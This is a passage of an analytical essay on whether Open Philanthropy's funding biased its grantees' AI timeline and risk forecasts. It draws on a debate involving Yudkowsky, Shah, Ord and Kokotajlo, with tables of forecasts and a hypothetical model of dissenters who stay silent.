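Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In his post, he had compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells everyone it has a 10% chance of sinking within the week, while others are trying to get people into the lifeboats. Shlegeris replied that, for the comparison to hold, the passenger would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly. Yudkowsky then argued that researchers produce harmful papers when a funder tells them that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone. When a reader asked how a funder's attitude could spoil the work of sincere researchers, he said he expected a mixture of selection and researchers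 "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", but he had no estimate of how much each contributed.

### How much disagreement was safe?

Alongside his 2021 probabilities for transformative AI, Karnofsky published the range of other people's estimates that he could understand. A cautious grantee could have used that range as a guide.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Estimates he could sympathise with |
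|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

Most of the dates that grantees later published fit within this range, allowing for differences in what each forecast was about. Erdil's 30% chance of full automation of remote work within ten years is well inside it. The default version of Epoch's Direct Approach, with a median of 2036, is at the upper edge. The tournament's superforecasters, who gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070, were far below it. A grantee could therefore disagree with Cotra by a decade or more in either direction and still hold a view that the head of the funder had publicly called understandable, unless the grantee thought AI would probably arrive by 2036. Karnofsky has since moved outside his own range, and in the 2025 discussion he put the chance by about 2031 at more than half.

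Karnofsky had set a similar range for risk, writing in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's 5%, which Yudkowsky treated as the funder's position, is below that range. Shlegeris said he had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and that most of the staff who made grants because of AI risk had higher ones. Yudkowsky considered disaster nearly certain, which presumably put him above the range, so MIRI had more reason than most grantees to worry about how far its views were from Karnofsky's.

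### Private forecasts and late publication

Yudkowsky had made the same charge against effective altruists at Oxford, naming MacAskill as an example. MacAskill accepted that he had been wrong about timelines but denied that he was representative of the group. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, then produced records of a survey from 2017. He had asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing one another's answers. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

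The median answer was 2034, only 17 years away at the time, and six of the eight participants expected AGI well before Cotra's later median of 2050. This is good evidence against the claim about Oxford, because the participants wrote their answers down years before ChatGPT and had no audience to impress. But the exercise was private, so it can't show whether they were as willing to give these dates in public or to a funder.

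A commenter offered a public example from the same year, a report for Finland's foreign ministry that Oxford researchers had worked on. It cited a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. This is weaker evidence than Ord's, since the report only repeated other people's forecasts and no one risked their reputation on them.

Shah did not believe that Open Philanthropy had held back Davidson's takeoff model, which implied an earlier date than Cotra's, until short timelines became respectable. He acknowledged that a cynic might suspect this because the draft came out two months after ChatGPT. But he thought a large dysfunctional organisation could not move that fast. In those two months, executives would have had to notice the change of mood and adopt a new strategy, someone would have had to find and polish the suppressed report, and the communications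 staff would have had to approve it.

An engineer on the project confirmed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the report was almost final well before ChatGPT came out, so Davidson did not write it in response to the change in mood that followed. Open Philanthropy could still have delayed publication out of nervousness. Shah's ordinary explanation is more likely, since the funder's reports usually took more than a year and went through a long expert review.

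### Which way would a flatterer lean?

Yudkowsky used superforecasters as his example of grantees pleasing their funder. He wrote that a grantmaker could hire a group of them and "get back 1% probability on AI IMO gold by 2025" (a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad). One reader corrected the figure to at least 5%, which was still much too low.

Another commenter found the example absurd for a different reason. Superforecasters expected slower progress and much less danger than Open Philanthropy's staff did. They expected the largest training run to cost only $100 million in 2030, a tenth of what Cotra had forecast for 2025. The commenter argued that forecasters trying to please the funder would have given higher numbers, and that a funder looking for agreement would have picked different forecasters. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that nearly everyone,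 including superforecasters, had underestimated AI.

Yudkowsky answered that a funder may not want what it says it wants. In his view, Open Philanthropy liked to look daring but its opinions were not extreme enough, so it welcomed criticism that pushed it further towards safe, respectable views. He compared this to an old joke in which a critic bravely tells a dictator that the country needs two of him. He pointed to the 2023 essay contest, where the prizes went to entries arguing for later or less dangerous AI. He reasoned that if he could predict which way the prizes would go, professional forecasters could also work out which kind of disagreement the funder secretly wanted.

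The commenter replied that a dysfunctional funder might just as easily want forecasters to be more alarmed than it was, because its own views would then look moderate. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If the hidden wish could run in either direction, early forecasts would have fitted the theory as well as late ones, so neither can count in its favour. He needed separate evidence of which wish Open Philanthropy had. The contest is some evidence, but Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges to the judges' views, and the judges said afterwards that the essays had not moved them much.

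The timing also counts against him. The tournament closed before Open Philanthropy recommended any grant to the institute, and its participants earned money for accuracy and for predicting one another's answers. A forecaster who skewed an answer to suit a possible future funder of the organisers would have given up a likely reward for an unlikely one.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, saying he should move somewhat towards the view that superforecasters were simply worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy and had delivered "an honest terrible report". But he still found it strange that they had done so much worse than prediction markets. Another reader suggested that the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold draw many of their users from people who work in AI or worry about it. That would also be a selection effect, but not one caused by a funder's choices.

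Grantees' analyses from before ChatGPT do lean the way Yudkowsky described. Hanson, Lohn and Musser, and Thorstad all argued for slower change than people worried about AI expected. The main exception is Yudkowsky's own 2021 essay, which he wrote as his institute's grant was running out. Epoch's forecasts of earlier dates came after ChatGPT, so by his rule they don't count. However, the same pattern would appear without any pressure if most researchers in those years expected slow progress, whoever paid them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing grantees with similar researchers who had no grant from Open Philanthropy.

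Even that comparison is difficult, because public lists of grants can evidently miss some of the people a funder pays. The commenter had cited another set of forecasts, commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, as an independent example of the same mistake. Steinhardt then joined the discussion to say that Open Philanthropy had funded those forecasts as well. The commenter had searched its grants and found nothing, probably because the money went directly to Hypermind, the company that ran the forecasting. Steinhardt guessed that the funding had changed little except which company he used. He added that some strong forecasters with a focus on AI, whom he had consulted as a check, had also been surprised by the speed of progress.

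### What a count of contradictions can show

Defenders of Open Philanthropy can cite several grantees who publicly contradicted it. How much pressure grantees could still have faced to agree depends on how many others disagreed but said nothing. In each of the following hypothetical cases, 20 grantees write an analysis of when AI will arrive.

| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure | No pressure, but selection |
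|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees who write an analysis | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Disagree with the funder | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Disagree but stay silent | 2 (20% of them) | 8 (50% of them) | 0 |
| Publish a contradiction | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Publish an analysis that agrees | 10 | 4 | 12 |

In all three columns, eight grantees publicly contradict the funder. In the last column, every grantee who disagrees says so publicly, but the funder has chosen people who are more likely than others in the field to agree with it. An outsider who knows only that eight grantees disagreed in public can't tell which column describes the real situation.

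The count does set a limit. If a share d of the 20 grantees disagrees, then

share of dissenters who stay silent = 1 − 8/(20 × d).

The share of dissenters who stayed silent could be anywhere from zero, if 40% of grantees disagree with the forecasts, to 60%, if all of them do. The eight contradictions therefore rule out a funder that silences nine in ten dissenters, but not one that silences just over half. Narrowing the range would require knowing how many grantees disagree, including those who haven't said so.

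Knowing how many grantees published analyses that agreed with the funder would help distinguish mild from strong pressure only if grantees who withhold their disagreement publish nothing. In that case, 8 of 18 published analyses contradict the funder under mild pressure, and 8 of 12 do under strong pressure. The funder applying more pressure looks more tolerant because disagreement was so common among its grantees to begin with. If these grantees instead publish softened conclusions, 8 of 20 analyses contradict the funder in both cases. A list of known contradictions is even less informative because it omits the total number of published analyses.

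People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to money. Yudkowsky wrote that he had expected his 2021 essay to have almost no effect on Open Philanthropy, and had therefore put no more effort into persuading it. He also thought the title of the AI 2027 scenario would damage its authors' credibility, but he didn't tell them because he assumed they would ignore him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, replied that they would probably have changed it. Yudkowsky had stayed silent because he misjudged how they would react, and they were not funding him. Some of the silent dissenters in the table may have done the same, and counting them would make the funder look more intimidating than it was.

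### Testing the three kinds of influence

Selection, anticipation and persuasion would each leave different traces, and a published contradiction tells against only some of them.

| Influence | What it predicts | What a published contradiction can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Grantees agreed with the funder before their first grant, and agree more than similar researchers without one | That the funder supports only people who agree with it |
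| Anticipation | Grantees disagree more in private than in public, and speak up when they have little to lose | That no grantee who needs a renewal will disagree |
| Persuasion | Funded and unfunded readers move towards the funder's view after reading the same arguments | That everyone who studies the arguments accepts them |

To be good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not select grantees for agreeing with it, a disagreement must predate the grant. Before it first funded Hanson or MIRI, Open Philanthropy knew that Hanson doubted a sudden takeoff and that MIRI was unusually pessimistic, so it clearly did not require agreement. Sevilla's scepticism about AI risk is much weaker evidence. He says it grew as he learned more, so the funder may have chosen Epoch when its founders' views were closer to its own. Neither kind of case rules out a mild preference for like-minded applicants, which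 would show up mainly among the people it turned down.

A contradiction counts most against the idea that grantees anticipate what the funder wants if the grantee still depends on the money and believes the funder will dislike the result. The second condition is hard to check when the funder's staff keep their views to themselves, as Shah said they did. Yudkowsky's theory of hidden wishes also casts the most doubt on this condition, because grantees who think the funder secretly enjoys being told that AI is far away could publish a late date to please it.

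Of the three, persuasion is the easiest to mistake for something worse. Kokotajlo said that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. He considered his later forecasts a continuation of her work, although his date was 20 years earlier. Yudkowsky objected that if one model can give 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His case shows that a funder's report can influence how people think even when they reach a different conclusion, and counting only contradictory dates would miss that influence.

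Shah's remark about reputation describes people who defer to Open Philanthropy because its staff seem clever, rather than because an argument convinced them or they want to protect a grant. Unfunded people would defer for the same reason, so agreement among grantees would look like an effect of funding even though prestige caused it.

Yudkowsky's own explanation of the funder's errors also makes it harder to attribute grantees' conclusions to their funding. He wrote on the EA Forum, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that Open Philanthropy's staff were sincere but had failed at the hard problem of forming beliefs that were not influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". If the same social pressure acted on the staff, their grantees and everyone else they knew, all of them would have held similar views and changed them together once ChatGPT shifted the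 mood, even if no grant had influenced anyone.

The best evidence on anticipation would come from comparing what grantees believed with what they published. Ord's exercise recorded the private beliefs of eight people. A commenter who read the account of the confidential 2018 talk wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it can later be used to prove that the text existed and has not changed. If grantees posted a hash of their forecast before each renewal and released the text after their funding ended, readers could see how many had privately forecast a different date.
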